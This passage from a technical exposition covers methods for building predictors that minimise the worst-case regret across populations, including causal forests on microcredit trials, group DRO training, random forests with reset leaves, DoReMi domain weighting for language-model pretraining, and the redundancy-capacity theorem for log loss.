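The application to real data uses four randomised experiments on whether access to small loans raises the profits of poor households. In Bosnia, the experimenters offered loans to individual applicants whom the lender would otherwise have narrowly rejected, while in Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco they randomised whole communities. The average interest rate was 13.5% in Morocco and 100% in Mexico. Zhang and colleagues treat these differences as part of each site's effect function, so "the effect of microcredit" means something slightly different in each country.

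They fitted a causal forest, a version of random forests for estimating treatment effects, in each country. The average estimated effect on profit was $0.18 in Mongolia, $27 in Mexico, $54 in Bosnia and $104 in Morocco. Minimax regret put half the weight on Mongolia and half on Morocco. Maximin gain put all its weight on Mongolia, where the effects are closest to zero.

Zhang and colleagues then built twelve artificial target populations by mixing the four countries in different proportions. The table shows the mean squared error, in squared dollars, for five of them and the largest error across all twelve.

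| Target population | Pooled | Minimax regret | Maximin gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the original data | 190 | 404 | 5,019 |
| Equal shares | 296 | 35 | 2,026 |
| Five eighths from Mongolia | 1,102 | 687 | 497 |
| Five eighths from Morocco | 214 | 515 | 5,418 |
| 40% each from Mongolia and Morocco | 224 | 6 | 2,285 |
| Worst of the twelve | 1,102 | 687 | 5,418 |

Minimax regret had the lowest error in eight of the twelve cases. Pooling had the lowest error in three, all close to the original data, in which Morocco has the largest sample.

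Most of this comes from the overall level of the effects. The midpoint between the average effects in Mongolia and Morocco is about $52, and the average effect in the equal mixture is about $46. The squared difference is about 34, almost all of the reported 35. The midpoint is also very close to the average effect in Bosnia, although Bosnia has no weight.

The test is easier than it looks. The true effects are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues took weighted averages of the fitted forests as the truth. The errors in the table therefore exclude any error in the forests themselves, and every target lies in the convex hull by construction. Also, no country makes up more than five eighths of any target. For a target entirely like Mongolia, the minimax-regret prediction would be off by about $52, a squared error of about 2,700.

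They also left out each country in turn and predicted its effects from the other three. Minimax regret again had the lowest worst-case error, 1,806 against 2,278 for pooling. But some of these figures don't fit the estimated effects. With Mexico left out, maximin gain should predict almost zero, and no estimated effect in Mexico exceeds $49.20, so the method's squared error there should be at most about 2,400. The reported value is 4,768, which makes the results for the mixtures safer evidence than these.

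### The same steps for a different criterion

Combining separate models for the worst case began with maximin gain. *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014), short for "maximin aggregating", replaced the fourth step with a simpler one that chooses the weights to minimize the average squared prediction, $\sum_{k,l}\gamma_k\gamma_l \hat G_{kl}$. For A, B and C, this step puts all the weight on A.

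Fitting the models separately was appealing partly because it is fast. If computing time grows with the square of the number of records, fitting ten equal groups separately takes a tenth of the time of fitting them together, and the ten fits can run in parallel. Bühlmann and Meinshausen also show that adding a population either leaves the maximin-gain predictor unchanged or moves it closer to zero. Minimax regret has no such protection against an extreme population, so anyone combining models for it should examine those with positive weight before trusting the result.

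Magging assumes that all populations have the same covariance matrix. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption by computing the matrix used to combine the models over the covariates of one target population, as Zhang and colleagues do. They also correct this matrix for errors in the fitted models, because many methods shrink their predictions towards the average, which makes the entries too small. To estimate the error, they split each population's data in two, fit a model on each half, and compare its predictions with the responses in the other half. For instance, if a model's predictions are all 20% too small, its diagonal entry is 0.64 times the true value before the correction and 0.96 times after it.

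The correction removes the error that is proportional to the models' errors and leaves error on the order of their square. In simulations with three populations and 100 to 1,000 records in each, it made the weights and the final predictor more accurate. Wang and colleagues designed it for maximin gain, but minimax regret uses the same matrix, so the correction should help there too.

Their main test used air pollution in Beijing. They fitted models at five monitoring stations to predict fine-particle pollution from the weather, then combined them for each of seven other stations using only that station's weather data. Over 16 seasons, they compared the combined predictor's smallest gain across the seven stations with the smallest gains from pooling, pooling with reweighted records, and group DRO. The combined predictor did best in every season except the winter of 2015, when group DRO was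 slightly ahead. Unlike the microcredit mixtures, the seven stations were real places with measurements to check the predictions against. The comparison with group DRO is harder to interpret because it used neural networks, while the other methods used boosted trees. They also measured gain rather than regret, so the test supports the fit-then-combine procedure more than it supports minimax regret.

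### What separate fitting costs

Each model is fitted to only a fraction of the data, and minimax regret relies on the most extreme models. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size each have a model with one coefficient, and its true value is the same in all of them, so pooling would be ideal. Their estimates still differ by chance. The pooled estimate is the average of the 100, while the minimax-regret estimate is halfway between the smallest and the largest. If the errors are normally distributed, the minimax-regret estimate has about nine times the variance of the pooled estimate.

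Estimation error also distorts the weights. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, and $v_k$ is the mean squared error of model $k$, the objective in step 4 is on average

$$D(\gamma) + \sum_k \gamma_k(1-\gamma_k)\,v_k.$$

An inaccurate model thus gets a bonus, much as a noisy population does under minimax risk. For least squares with $p$ coefficients and $n_k$ records, $v_k$ is roughly $p\,\sigma_k^2/n_k$, so noise again affects the weights when samples are small. With 100 records in C, the bonus is 0.32 per unit of weight, too small to offset the penalty of 2 per unit for giving C weight. With fewer than about 16 records, C would tend to get a positive weight because its model is inaccurate.

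A third drawback is that the combined predictor can ignore much of the data on effects that the populations share. If age has the same effect in a hundred hospitals, all their patients could help to estimate it, but the combined predictor takes the effect of age only from the supporting hospitals, which may be few. One remedy is to fit a single model to the pooled data, fit a model to each hospital's residuals with some shrinkage towards zero, combine the hospital models, and add the pooled model back. Adding it back is valid because the weights depend only on differences between the models. However, too much shrinkage hides real differences between hospitals, and fitting the pooled model requires either shared records or a method that works without them.

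### When no weighted average is good enough

So far, every model has been judged on the same set of covariates. But each hospital often cares about its own patients, who differ from those at other hospitals. The best predictor may then not be a weighted average of the separate models, even if each of those models is perfect.

For linear predictors, the formula of Mo and colleagues given earlier shows why. It weights each population's coefficients by its matrix of second moments, $\Sigma_k$, as well as by $\gamma_k$. If all the matrices are equal, they cancel and leave a weighted average of the coefficients. Otherwise, the combined coefficient on one covariate can depend on the populations' coefficients on the others. For example, suppose there are only two populations, A and B, with coefficients (1, 0) and (5, 0), and the two covariates have correlation 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. The best weighted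 average is still (3, 0), with a regret of 4 in both populations. But with $\gamma_k = ½$ for each, the formula gives (3, −1), which has a regret of 3 in both and is the minimax-regret predictor.

Neither hospital's own model uses the second covariate, $X_2$, but this predictor does because $X_2$ carries information about which hospital a patient comes from. Among patients with a high $X_1$, those with a high $X_2$ are more likely to be in A, where stays are shorter, so their prediction should be lower.

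For linear models, a hospital can send $\Sigma_k$ along with its coefficients, and together these determine its regret for any linear predictor. With twelve coefficients, the hospital sends 90 numbers and no patient records. More flexible models have no such short summary.

Freni and colleagues give a starker example with a single covariate between −4 and 4. Three populations have slopes of 3, −3 and 2. In the first and third, 90% of the covariate values are positive, and in the second 90% are negative. Every weighted average of the three response functions is a straight line through zero, and the best is the flat line, with a worst regret of 48. A bent line, with slope 2.4 for positive values and −2.4 for negative ones, has a worst regret of 17.28. It does better because positive values mostly come from populations with a positive slope.

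The bent line loses its advantage if the covariates no longer indicate which population a patient comes from. Suppose a new population has the slope of the first or second one, but its covariate values are spread evenly from −4 to 4. The bent line then has a regret of about 79, compared with 48 for the flat line. Combining separate models is therefore the right procedure when the target's covariates are known, but not when a single predictor must work for each existing population's own patients.

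In a simulation where both the covariates and the response functions differed between three populations, Freni and colleagues measured how far several methods' predictions were from those of the true minimax-risk predictor. The average squared distance was 4.48 for a weighted average of random forests fitted separately in each population, 6.97 for one forest fitted to the pooled data, and 2.25 for a forest trained directly to minimise the largest error.

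## Training one model directly against the worst population

When hospitals admit different kinds of patients, the best shared predictor may not be a weighted average of their separate models. One can instead fit a single model to all the hospitals' data, with a weight for each hospital, and adjust the weights until the largest regret stops falling. Unlike averaging separate models, this requires calculations on the patient records in every round.

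The procedure simulates the game described earlier, in which one player chooses a predictor and an opponent chooses the population to evaluate it on.

1. Fit a model to each population alone and record its average loss there. This estimates the baseline risk, and one does it only once.
2. Give every population the same weight.
3. Fit one model to all the data, minimising the weighted average of the populations' risks.
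4. Compute the model's regret in each population, raise the weights of those with high regret, and return to step 3.

The baseline risks matter only in step 4. Without them, the same loop would minimise the largest raw error.

### Three rounds on A, B and C

Agarwal and Zhang use a standard rule for step 4, the exponentiated-gradient update. If $f_t$ is the model fitted in round $t$ with weights $\gamma_{t,k}$, the next weights are

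$$\gamma_{t+1,k} = \frac{\gamma_{t,k}\, \exp\big(\eta\, \text{Regret}_k(f_t)\big)}{\sum_l \gamma_{t,l}\, \exp\big(\eta\, \text{Regret}_l(f_t)\big)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights react. The weighted fit for A, B and C is the weighted average of their coefficients. With $\eta = 0.1$ and unlimited data, the first three rounds are as follows.

| Round | Weights on A, B, C | Fitted coefficients | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Weighted average regret |
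|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (2.67, 0.33) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.42, 0.26 | (2.93, 0.26) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.46, 0.21 | (3.04, 0.21) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

B has the largest regret in the first two rounds, so its weight rises and the fit moves towards it. By the third round the fit has moved slightly too far, and hospital A has the largest regret. C's weight falls every round. Once the regrets are near 4 for A and B and near 2 for C, C's weight shrinks by about 18% per round relative to the other two, and it falls below 1% after twenty more rounds.

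The last column is the dual objective $D(\gamma)$, a lower bound on every predictor's worst regret. After three rounds, we therefore know that the smallest achievable worst regret is between 3.5 and 4.2, even without knowing that it is 4. As long as the weighted fit is exact, we can stop when the gap between these bounds is small enough.

Shared covariates are not necessary. In the earlier example where the covariates are correlated differently in A and B, the first round, which uses equal weights, already gives the minimax-regret predictor, (3, −1).

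### Why the average of the rounds carries the guarantee

With a step size of $\eta = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, the weights change too much each round. The second round gives B 73% of the weight and the third gives A 90%, and the rounds eventually alternate between roughly (1.1, 0) and (4.9, 0). Each of these points has a regret of about 15 in either A or B, although their average, (3, 0), is the right answer.

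The proof explains why the average works. Let $R^*$ be the smallest achievable worst regret. In each round, the fitted model has the lowest weighted average regret of any model in the class, so its weighted average is no higher than the minimax-regret predictor's, which is at most $R^*$. The other half of the argument is about the opponent. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in the 1990s that, over many rounds, an opponent who uses this kind of update does almost as well as one who had picked the single best population in hindsight. If all regrets are between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ suits the number of rounds $T$, the two halves together give

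$$\max_k \; \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \text{Regret}_k(f_t) \;\le\; R^* + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

The left-hand side averages each population's regret over the rounds before taking the maximum. When the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared and absolute loss are, the regret of the average predictor $\frac1T\sum_t f_t$ in each population is at most its average regret over the rounds, so the average predictor satisfies the same bound. If one can't average the models, one can draw a round at random for each patient and use that round's model, and the bound then holds for the expected regret.

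The worst regret of a single round's predictor can be far above the lowest possible. Suppose the response is always 0 in one population and always 1 in another, the loss is absolute error, and a predictor is a number between 0 and 1. Both baseline risks are zero. With equal weights, every prediction fits equally well, so suppose the fitting routine returns 0 in that case. Its regret is then 1 in the second population, whose weight rises above one half, which makes 1 the best fit. That prediction has a regret of 1 in the first population, so the weights become equal again and the routine returns 0. The predictor from every round therefore has a worst regret of 1. Averaging the predictions over an even number of rounds gives ½, whose worst regret is ½, the lowest possible.

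Agarwal and Zhang claim more than this in their Proposition 11. They take the maximum over populations within each round, average over the rounds, and conclude that some single round reaches the bound. If the two populations in the example supply equal amounts of data, the bound after $T$ rounds is $½ + 4\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$, which is below 1 for 45 rounds or more, but the maximum over populations is 1 in every round. The maximum has to come after the averaging. The same error explains their claim that the minimax-regret predictor is always a weighted fit, since their proof of it picks out the best single round. An earlier example with three available predictors contradicted that claim.

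The last round can have a lower worst regret than the average. For A, B and C with $\eta = 0.1$, the third round has a worst regret of 4.2, but the average of the three rounds has 4.6 because it still includes the poor first fit. Regrets on the training data take little computation, so it makes sense to check both and keep the better one.

The bound also usually overestimates the number of rounds needed. It guarantees a result within 0.01 of the optimum after about 5,500 rounds with three populations and 23,000 with a hundred. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of populations, though the work in each round grows in proportion to it. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $n^2$ rounds for $n$ records, to keep the error from stopping early below the error from having a finite sample. For a thousand patients, that would be a million fits. Few problems need so many, but halving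 the guaranteed error always takes four times as many rounds.

### A faster method for smooth losses

Mo and colleagues' method takes far fewer steps when each population's average loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at most some constant $L$ and at least some $\mu > 0$. Linear regression with squared loss meets both conditions if every hospital has enough patients.

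Repeatedly taking a gradient step to reduce the regret of the worst population works badly, because the largest regret has a kink wherever two populations tie for it, and the solution nearly always lies on such a kink. At the pooled predictor (1.5, 0.1), for example, B has the largest regret, and a gradient step of length $1/L$ moves the coefficients to (5, 0). A then has the largest regret, and the next step moves them to (1, 0). The method alternates between these two points forever.

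Mo and colleagues look at all the gradients together. From the current coefficients $\theta$, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute each population's regret $Q_k$ and the gradient $\nabla_k$ of its average loss.
2. Find the weights $\gamma$, non-negative and summing to one, that maximise
$$\sum_k \gamma_k Q_k - \frac{1}{2L}\Big\|\sum_k \gamma_k \nabla_k\Big\|^2.$$
3. Replace $\theta$ with $\theta - \frac1L \sum_k \gamma_k \nabla_k$.

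The second step replaces each population's regret with an upper bound, a parabola with curvature $L$ that touches the true regret at $\theta$, and minimises the largest of these parabolas exactly. This minimisation is a quadratic programme with one unknown per population. It accounts for populations that are not the worst now but would become the worst after the step.

In the example, the pooled predictor is (1.5, 0.1), with regrets of 0.26 for A, 12.26 for B and 1.06 for C. The gradients are (1, 0.2) for A, (−7, 0.2) for B and (−1, −1.8) for C, and $L = 2$. The quadratic programme gives A and B weights of ½ each and C a weight of 0, so the combined gradient is (−3, 0.2). Subtracting half of this gradient from the pooled predictor gives (3, 0), so the method needs only one step.

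It is this fast because the covariates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the parabolas coincide with the true regrets. In general, Mo and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the squared distance from the solution is at most

$$\Big(\frac{L-\mu}{L+\mu}\Big)^T$$

times its initial value. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, 35 steps reduce the squared distance by a factor of a thousand. If it is a hundred times $\mu$, as it can be with strongly correlated covariates, about 350 steps are necessary. Standardising the covariates first can help.

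The assumption fails when a hospital has fewer patients than the model has coefficients, because some changes in the coefficients then don't affect that hospital's average loss. Mo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients in such cases. This restores the curvature but also pulls the solution towards zero, so the penalty should be small if the analyst chose minimax regret because it is unaffected by common effects.

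### Random forests with reset leaves

Decision trees cannot be trained by gradient descent. A regression tree divides the covariate space into regions, called leaves, and predicts one number for each leaf, normally the average response there. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with a random choice of covariates at each split.

Freni and colleagues grow an ordinary forest on the pooled data and keep its leaves, but reset the numbers in them. Once the leaves are fixed, a tree's prediction is linear in its leaf values $\theta$. Let $y_k$ be the vector of responses in population $k$ and $A_k$ the matrix that records which leaf each of its $n_k$ observations falls in. The new values solve

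$$\min_{\theta,\, z} \; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A_k\theta - y_k\|^2 \le n_k\,(z + c_k) \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $c_k$ is zero for raw error and the estimated baseline risk for regret. The problem is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem for which fast standard software exists. With many leaves or populations, the software can fail to finish, so Freni and colleagues switch to slower iterative methods.

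Unlike in an ordinary tree, the best value for one leaf depends on the values in the others, because a small error in one leaf can offset a population's large error in another. If the worst-off population has nobody in a leaf, that leaf's value can vary without changing the largest error, as long as no other population's error exceeds it. The method then keeps the value close to the ordinary forest's.

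Resetting happens tree by tree. The forest as a whole is therefore not exactly optimal, but since squared error is convex, its largest error can't exceed the average of its trees' largest errors. A more serious limitation is that the leaves themselves still come from minimising pooled error. A split that helps only the worst-off population may never occur. Freni and colleagues therefore tried several alternatives that take the worst population into account earlier:

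- a local version, which chooses each split to reduce the largest error but sets only the values of the two new leaves;
- a global version, which recalculates every leaf value for each split it considers;
- a full search, which also considers splitting any leaf next instead of following a fixed order;
- a reweighted forest, which leaves the trees alone and gives them unequal weights chosen on held-out data.

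The comparison used 1,000 observations from three populations of equal size and was repeated 20 times. The single covariate is spread evenly between −4 and 4, and each response function is two straight lines that meet at zero. The slopes for negative and positive values are (−½, 4) in the first population, (3, ½) in the second and (5/2, 1) in the third. The noise has variance ¼ everywhere.

| Method | Largest error | Pooled error | Seconds |
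|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaves reset afterwards | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Local version | 18.06 | 14.71 | 7.27 |
| Global version | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Full search | 16.55 | 13.74 | 108.88 |
| Reweighted forest | 20.90 | 13.50 | 0.70 |
| Ideal for largest error | 16.58 | 13.92 | |
| Ideal for pooled error | 25.29 | 12.99 | |

Resetting the leaves lowers the largest error by about a third and raises the pooled error by 6%. The global version does slightly better but takes almost forty times as long. (Its largest error is a little below the ideal because of random variation in the test data.)

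These figures are for raw error. But since the noise is the same in all three populations, the predictor with the smallest largest error also has the smallest largest regret, and we can check the ideal value with the smallest enclosing ball. The average of $X^2$ is 16/3, and negative and positive values each contribute half of it. For a predictor with slopes $(a, b)$, the regret in a population with slopes $(\alpha_k, \beta_k)$ is therefore

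$$\frac83\Big[(a - \alpha_k)^2 + (b-\beta_k)^2\Big].$$

The problem is again to find the smallest circle around three points. The points (−½, 4) and (3, ½) are furthest apart, with a squared distance of 24.5. Their midpoint is (5/4, 9/4), at a squared distance of 6.125 from each. The third point, (5/2, 1), is at a squared distance of 3.125 from the midpoint, so it is inside the circle and gets no weight. The largest regret is 8/3 × 6.125 = 16.33, and adding the noise gives a largest error of 16.58, as in the table. The pooled slopes are the averages (5/3, 11/6), and the same formula gives a largest error of 25.29.

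This test is an easy one for resetting. With one covariate and a thousand observations, an ordinary forest cuts the line into small intervals anyway, so the criterion for choosing the cuts hardly matters. With many covariates, the leaves are coarser in most directions, and the criterion could matter more. Freni and colleagues didn't run the slower versions in their later comparisons, so there is little evidence on this.

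Those comparisons used five covariates and two to eight populations, with 2,000 training observations per population. When the populations had the same covariate distribution, resetting the leaves and combining separately fitted forests gave similar results, and the largest error across populations was much smaller with either method than with the pooled forest. When the covariate distribution also varied, resetting the leaves was best for every number of populations, and combining separate forests no longer reliably beat pooling. The results for regret were similar. Freni and colleagues also tested the method on housing data and on identical populations, as discussed in "Choosing between the pooled average and the worst case".

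### What neural networks lose

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, so in practice one can't be sure of having found the best weighted fit. Without the best fit, the weighted average regret is no longer a lower bound on what is achievable, so if training stalls, one can't tell how far the result is from the optimum. Most implementations take only one gradient step on the network for each update of the population weights anyway, rather than attempting a complete fit in each round.

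Averaging the networks from different rounds also becomes harder. One can still average their predictions, but that requires storing and running every network. Averaging their parameters leaves only one network to store and run, but it can predict badly even if the original networks predict well.

The baseline risks are uncertain too. A network trained on one hospital's data may not reach the lowest loss its architecture allows. If its loss is 3 when 1 was possible, the hospital's regret is underestimated by 2, and training will give that hospital too little weight. Linear regression avoids this problem because its baseline is the exact minimum loss on the sample.

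Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that most guarantees for worst-case training require convexity. General methods for non-convex problems are guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which can be a poor predictor even for a network with a single neuron. They study that one-neuron case and minimise the largest raw error over several populations. Under conditions on the covariates, their algorithm finds a neuron whose error on one mixture of the populations, the one on which the best neuron does worst, is at most a constant multiple of the best neuron's largest error. No efficient algorithm can reduce that constant to one when the responses can contain arbitrary errors, even with a single population.

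A guarantee of this kind only weakly limits regret. In the example, the lowest achievable worst-case error is 16, all of it noise in C. A guarantee with a constant of two would therefore allow an error of 32, which is a regret of 31 in a hospital with a noise level of 1.

Neural networks can do well without a guarantee. But in the simulation from the previous section where both covariates and response functions differed, Freni and colleagues found that a group DRO network did worse than all the forests, with an average squared distance of 11.88 from the ideal predictions. The network and the forest with reset leaves had the same objective, so the difference comes from the model and how well one can train it.

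### Excess loss in choosing training data for language models

The best-known use of these ideas with neural networks is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a method for choosing how much of a language model's training text should come from each domain, such as web pages, Wikipedia, books and computer code. It uses worst-case training on a small model to choose the proportions for a large one, then discards the small model.

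They first train a small reference model with the usual proportions. Then they train a second small model, the proxy, and raise the weight of each domain where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's. They use the exponential update above with two changes. They count the excess as zero for any token (a word or part of a word) on which the proxy is already better, and they mix in a small equal weight for every domain so that none disappears. They then discard the proxy and use the average of the weights over all training steps as the proportions for the large model.

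Xie and colleagues call the difference excess loss, but it isn't regret as defined here, because they use one reference model for all domains. Their objective is therefore a gain over a fixed baseline predictor. If the reference model were exactly the pooled predictor, it would also be the solution, as shown earlier, and the usual proportions would already be optimal. The useful information must come from stopping training well short of the optimum, when the proxy's loss exceeds the finished reference model's by more in some domains than in others.

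On the Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the training proportions for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of arXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the usual proportions, and it matched that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its predictions improved in all 22 domains, even those whose share fell. Using the proxy's raw loss alone gave smaller gains, which supports subtracting some baseline.

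But these gains are evidence about the training data, not about the quality of the worst-case model. A proxy with a billion parameters did worse in every domain than an ordinarily trained model of the same size. Its domain weights still helped the large model, though they differed a lot from those of the smaller proxy. Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimiser works less well for larger models.

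Later work has been less favourable. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that the weights swing sharply during training, because each step uses only a small, new batch of text from each domain. They trained billion-parameter models on different mixtures and compared their average scores on 13 benchmarks.

| Method for choosing proportions | Average score |
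|---|---|
| Manual choice | 45.75 |
| Web text only | 47.83 |
| DoReMi | 47.94 |
| RegMix, which predicts the loss of a mixture from many small training runs | 48.22 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 48.50 |

DoReMi beat the manual choice by 2.2 points but was only 0.1 ahead of using web text. It also took 87 times as much computation as the new method, which smooths out the swings by estimating a probability distribution over the weights. In a second test, with computer code and company emails as the target, DoReMi scored 38.18, close to the new method's 38.35 and well ahead of RegMix's 33.15. These scores are averages over tasks, so they don't measure how well any method protects the worst domain.

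Cao and colleagues tried to stabilise the weights in a different way, by penalising departures from equal weights and using the trend in recent weights to anticipate the next ones. In a short continued training run of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average score on 11 tasks was 49.87 with this method and 48.91 with a DoReMi-style update. About two thirds of the improvement came from a single task of yes-or-no questions, and they call the experiment preliminary.

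Others have applied the approach beyond pretraining. *ProMix* (2026) uses it for robots that learn by imitation, and shows why the baseline matters with a simple example. The model's loss is 0.90 in a noisy domain, where no model can do better, and 0.60 in another, where the reference model's loss is 0.10 lower. Raw loss puts all the weight on the noisy domain, which is the same problem as with hospital C, while excess loss puts it all on the domain where the model can still improve. Subtracting a baseline doesn't deal with every kind of noise, however. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains one model to imitate several others, warns that a few outliers can dominate the worst case, and combines worst-case training with statistical methods that limit the outliers' influence.

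### Decision policies from several sources

The same game can train a policy, which is a rule for making decisions. Suppose several hospitals have recorded each patient's treatment and outcome. The aim is a policy that chooses a treatment from a patient's covariates and works well wherever people use it. As with treatment effects, the records never include the outcome a patient would have had under another treatment.

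In *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, Liu defines a policy's regret in a population as how far it falls short of the best available policy there, and minimises the largest regret over mixtures of the sources. To estimate how well a policy would have done, Liu combines a model of the outcomes with a model of how doctors chose the treatments. This method, called doubly robust evaluation, gives a sound estimate if either model is accurate. An algorithm of the kind described above then adjusts the weights on the sources. Liu shows that the resulting policy's worst regret approaches the smallest achievable value as the total amount of data grows.

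Averaging the rounds is easier for treatment policies than for neural networks that predict. A policy may choose treatments at random, so it can draw one of the rounds for each patient and follow that round's recommendation. The expected outcome of this policy is exactly the average over the rounds, and this doesn't require convexity. Doctors and patients may not accept a random choice between treatments, however.

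## Probability forecasts and classification

Hospitals often want the probability of an event, such as a stay of more than a week, rather than a predicted number of days. The response is then 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squared loss still works for such data, but most models for them, from logistic regression to neural networks, minimise log loss, also called cross-entropy. The log loss of a forecast is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 0.9 therefore has a log loss of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't, and a forecast that gives probability 0 to the outcome that occurs has an infinite loss.

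### Regret under log loss

Let $p_k(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of response $y$ in population $k$ for patients with covariates $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the forecast. Adding and subtracting $\ln p_k$ splits the risk into two parts:

$$R_k(q) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[-\ln p_k(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}_k\left[\ln \frac{p_k(Y \mid X)}{q(Y \mid X)}\right].$$

The first part is the entropy of the response given the covariates, which takes the place of the noise level. If the model class contains $p_k$, the entropy is the baseline risk and the second part is the regret. For patients with given covariates, the second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the forecast,

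$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero if the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

For a yes-or-no response, the event probability $p$ determines the entropy,

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Two hospitals with the same response function can't differ in noise, as they could when the response was a number of days. With shared covariates, a new hospital whose response function is a weighted average of the old ones is therefore exactly a mixture of the old hospitals. A limit on raw risk then covers the same new hospitals as a limit on regret. But entropy still differs between hospitals with different event probabilities, so the objection to raw risk based on noise still applies.

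### Two hospitals and one kind of patient

Suppose all patients have the same covariates, and the event has probability 0.5 at one hospital and 0.9 at the other. As the forecast $q$ moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the regret rises at the first hospital and falls at the second, so the larger regret is smallest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{H(0.5) - H(0.9)}{0.9 - 0.5} = \frac{0.693 - 0.325}{0.4} = 0.920,$$

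and therefore $q \approx 0.715$.

| Forecast | Regret where the probability is 0.5 | Regret where it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.715 (minimax regret) | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 0.70 (midpoint) | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| 0.50 (minimax risk) | 0 | 0.368 |

The forecast would be the midpoint under squared loss. Log loss moves it towards 0.9 because the same gap in probability produces more regret when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

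As in Agarwal and Zhang's coin example, the minimax-risk forecast is 0.5 because any other forecast has a higher risk at the first hospital.

### The capacity of a channel

With more populations and covariates, the weights come from a dual problem much like the one for squared loss. For any weights $\gamma$, let $p_\gamma = \sum_k \gamma_k p_k$ be the mixture of the populations' probabilities. If the covariates are shared, then for every forecast $q$,

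$$\sum_k \gamma_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\gamma \,\|\, q) + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_\gamma),$$

where each divergence is an average over patients. To check this, write $\ln(p_k/q)$ as $\ln(p_k/p_\gamma) + \ln(p_\gamma/q)$ and average. The last sum, which we can call $I(\gamma)$, takes the place of $D(\gamma)$. It is a lower bound on every forecast's worst regret, and by the same minimax argument as for squared loss, the largest such bound can be reached:

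$$\min_q \max_k \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) = \max_\gamma I(\gamma).$$

The minimax-regret forecast is the mixture $p_\gamma$ at the maximising weights. As before, every population with positive weight has the same, maximal regret. In the example, the weights are 0.46 on the first hospital and 0.54 on the second.

Suppose someone draws a population with probabilities $\gamma$ and then a patient from it. $I(\gamma)$, the mutual information between population and response given the covariates, measures how much one learns on average about the population from the patient's outcome. Information theorists treat the population as a message and the response as the signal received through a noisy channel. The largest value of $I(\gamma)$ over all $\gamma$ is the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore the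 capacity of the channel from population to response, which in the example is 0.102 nats, or 0.148 bits, per patient.

Hospitals can therefore share a forecast with little regret if their outcomes are hard to tell apart. The minimax regret also has an upper limit, which it lacks under squared loss. An equal mixture of $K$ populations gives every outcome at least $1/K$ of the probability that any one population gives it, so its regret is at most $\ln K$ in every population. For a yes-or-no response, the worst regret need never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693, because a constant forecast of 0.5 stays within that limit.

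This result is called the redundancy-capacity theorem, after its use in data compression, where regret is the number of extra bits a code uses because its designer didn't know the source. Haussler (1996), in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy*, credits earlier versions to Gallager and to Davisson and Leon-Garcia, who assumed a finite set of possible observations. Haussler removes that restriction and allows infinitely many populations. The best forecast is then a mixture or a limit of mixtures. Haussler's setting has no covariates, but *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) uses a version with covariates that holds for any class of conditional distributions.

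### Forecasts that learn from a new hospital's outcomes

So far the forecaster has seen no outcomes from the new hospital. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) treats a forecaster who first sees a sample from the unknown population. The minimax regret is then the largest mutual information given that sample, and the best forecast is still a mixture, with weights updated by Bayes' rule.

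Suppose the forecaster in the example sees the outcome for one earlier patient from the new hospital. The best forecast for the next patient is about 0.76 if the earlier patient had the event and 0.57 if not. Seeing this one outcome lowers the worst expected regret only slightly, from 0.102 to 0.084.

The gain is larger over many patients. If a mixture gives population $k$ a starting weight of $w_k$ and updates the weight after each outcome, its total regret on that population is at most $\ln(1/w_k)$, however many patients follow. With 100 equally weighted hospitals, the total regret is at most 4.6 nats, or less than 0.005 nats per patient over a thousand patients.

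Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, refine this bound for very large model classes, whose capacity is often too high to give a useful guarantee. They count the weight of every model close to the true one. If the models within a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ have total weight $W$, the regret per observation is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{W}$$

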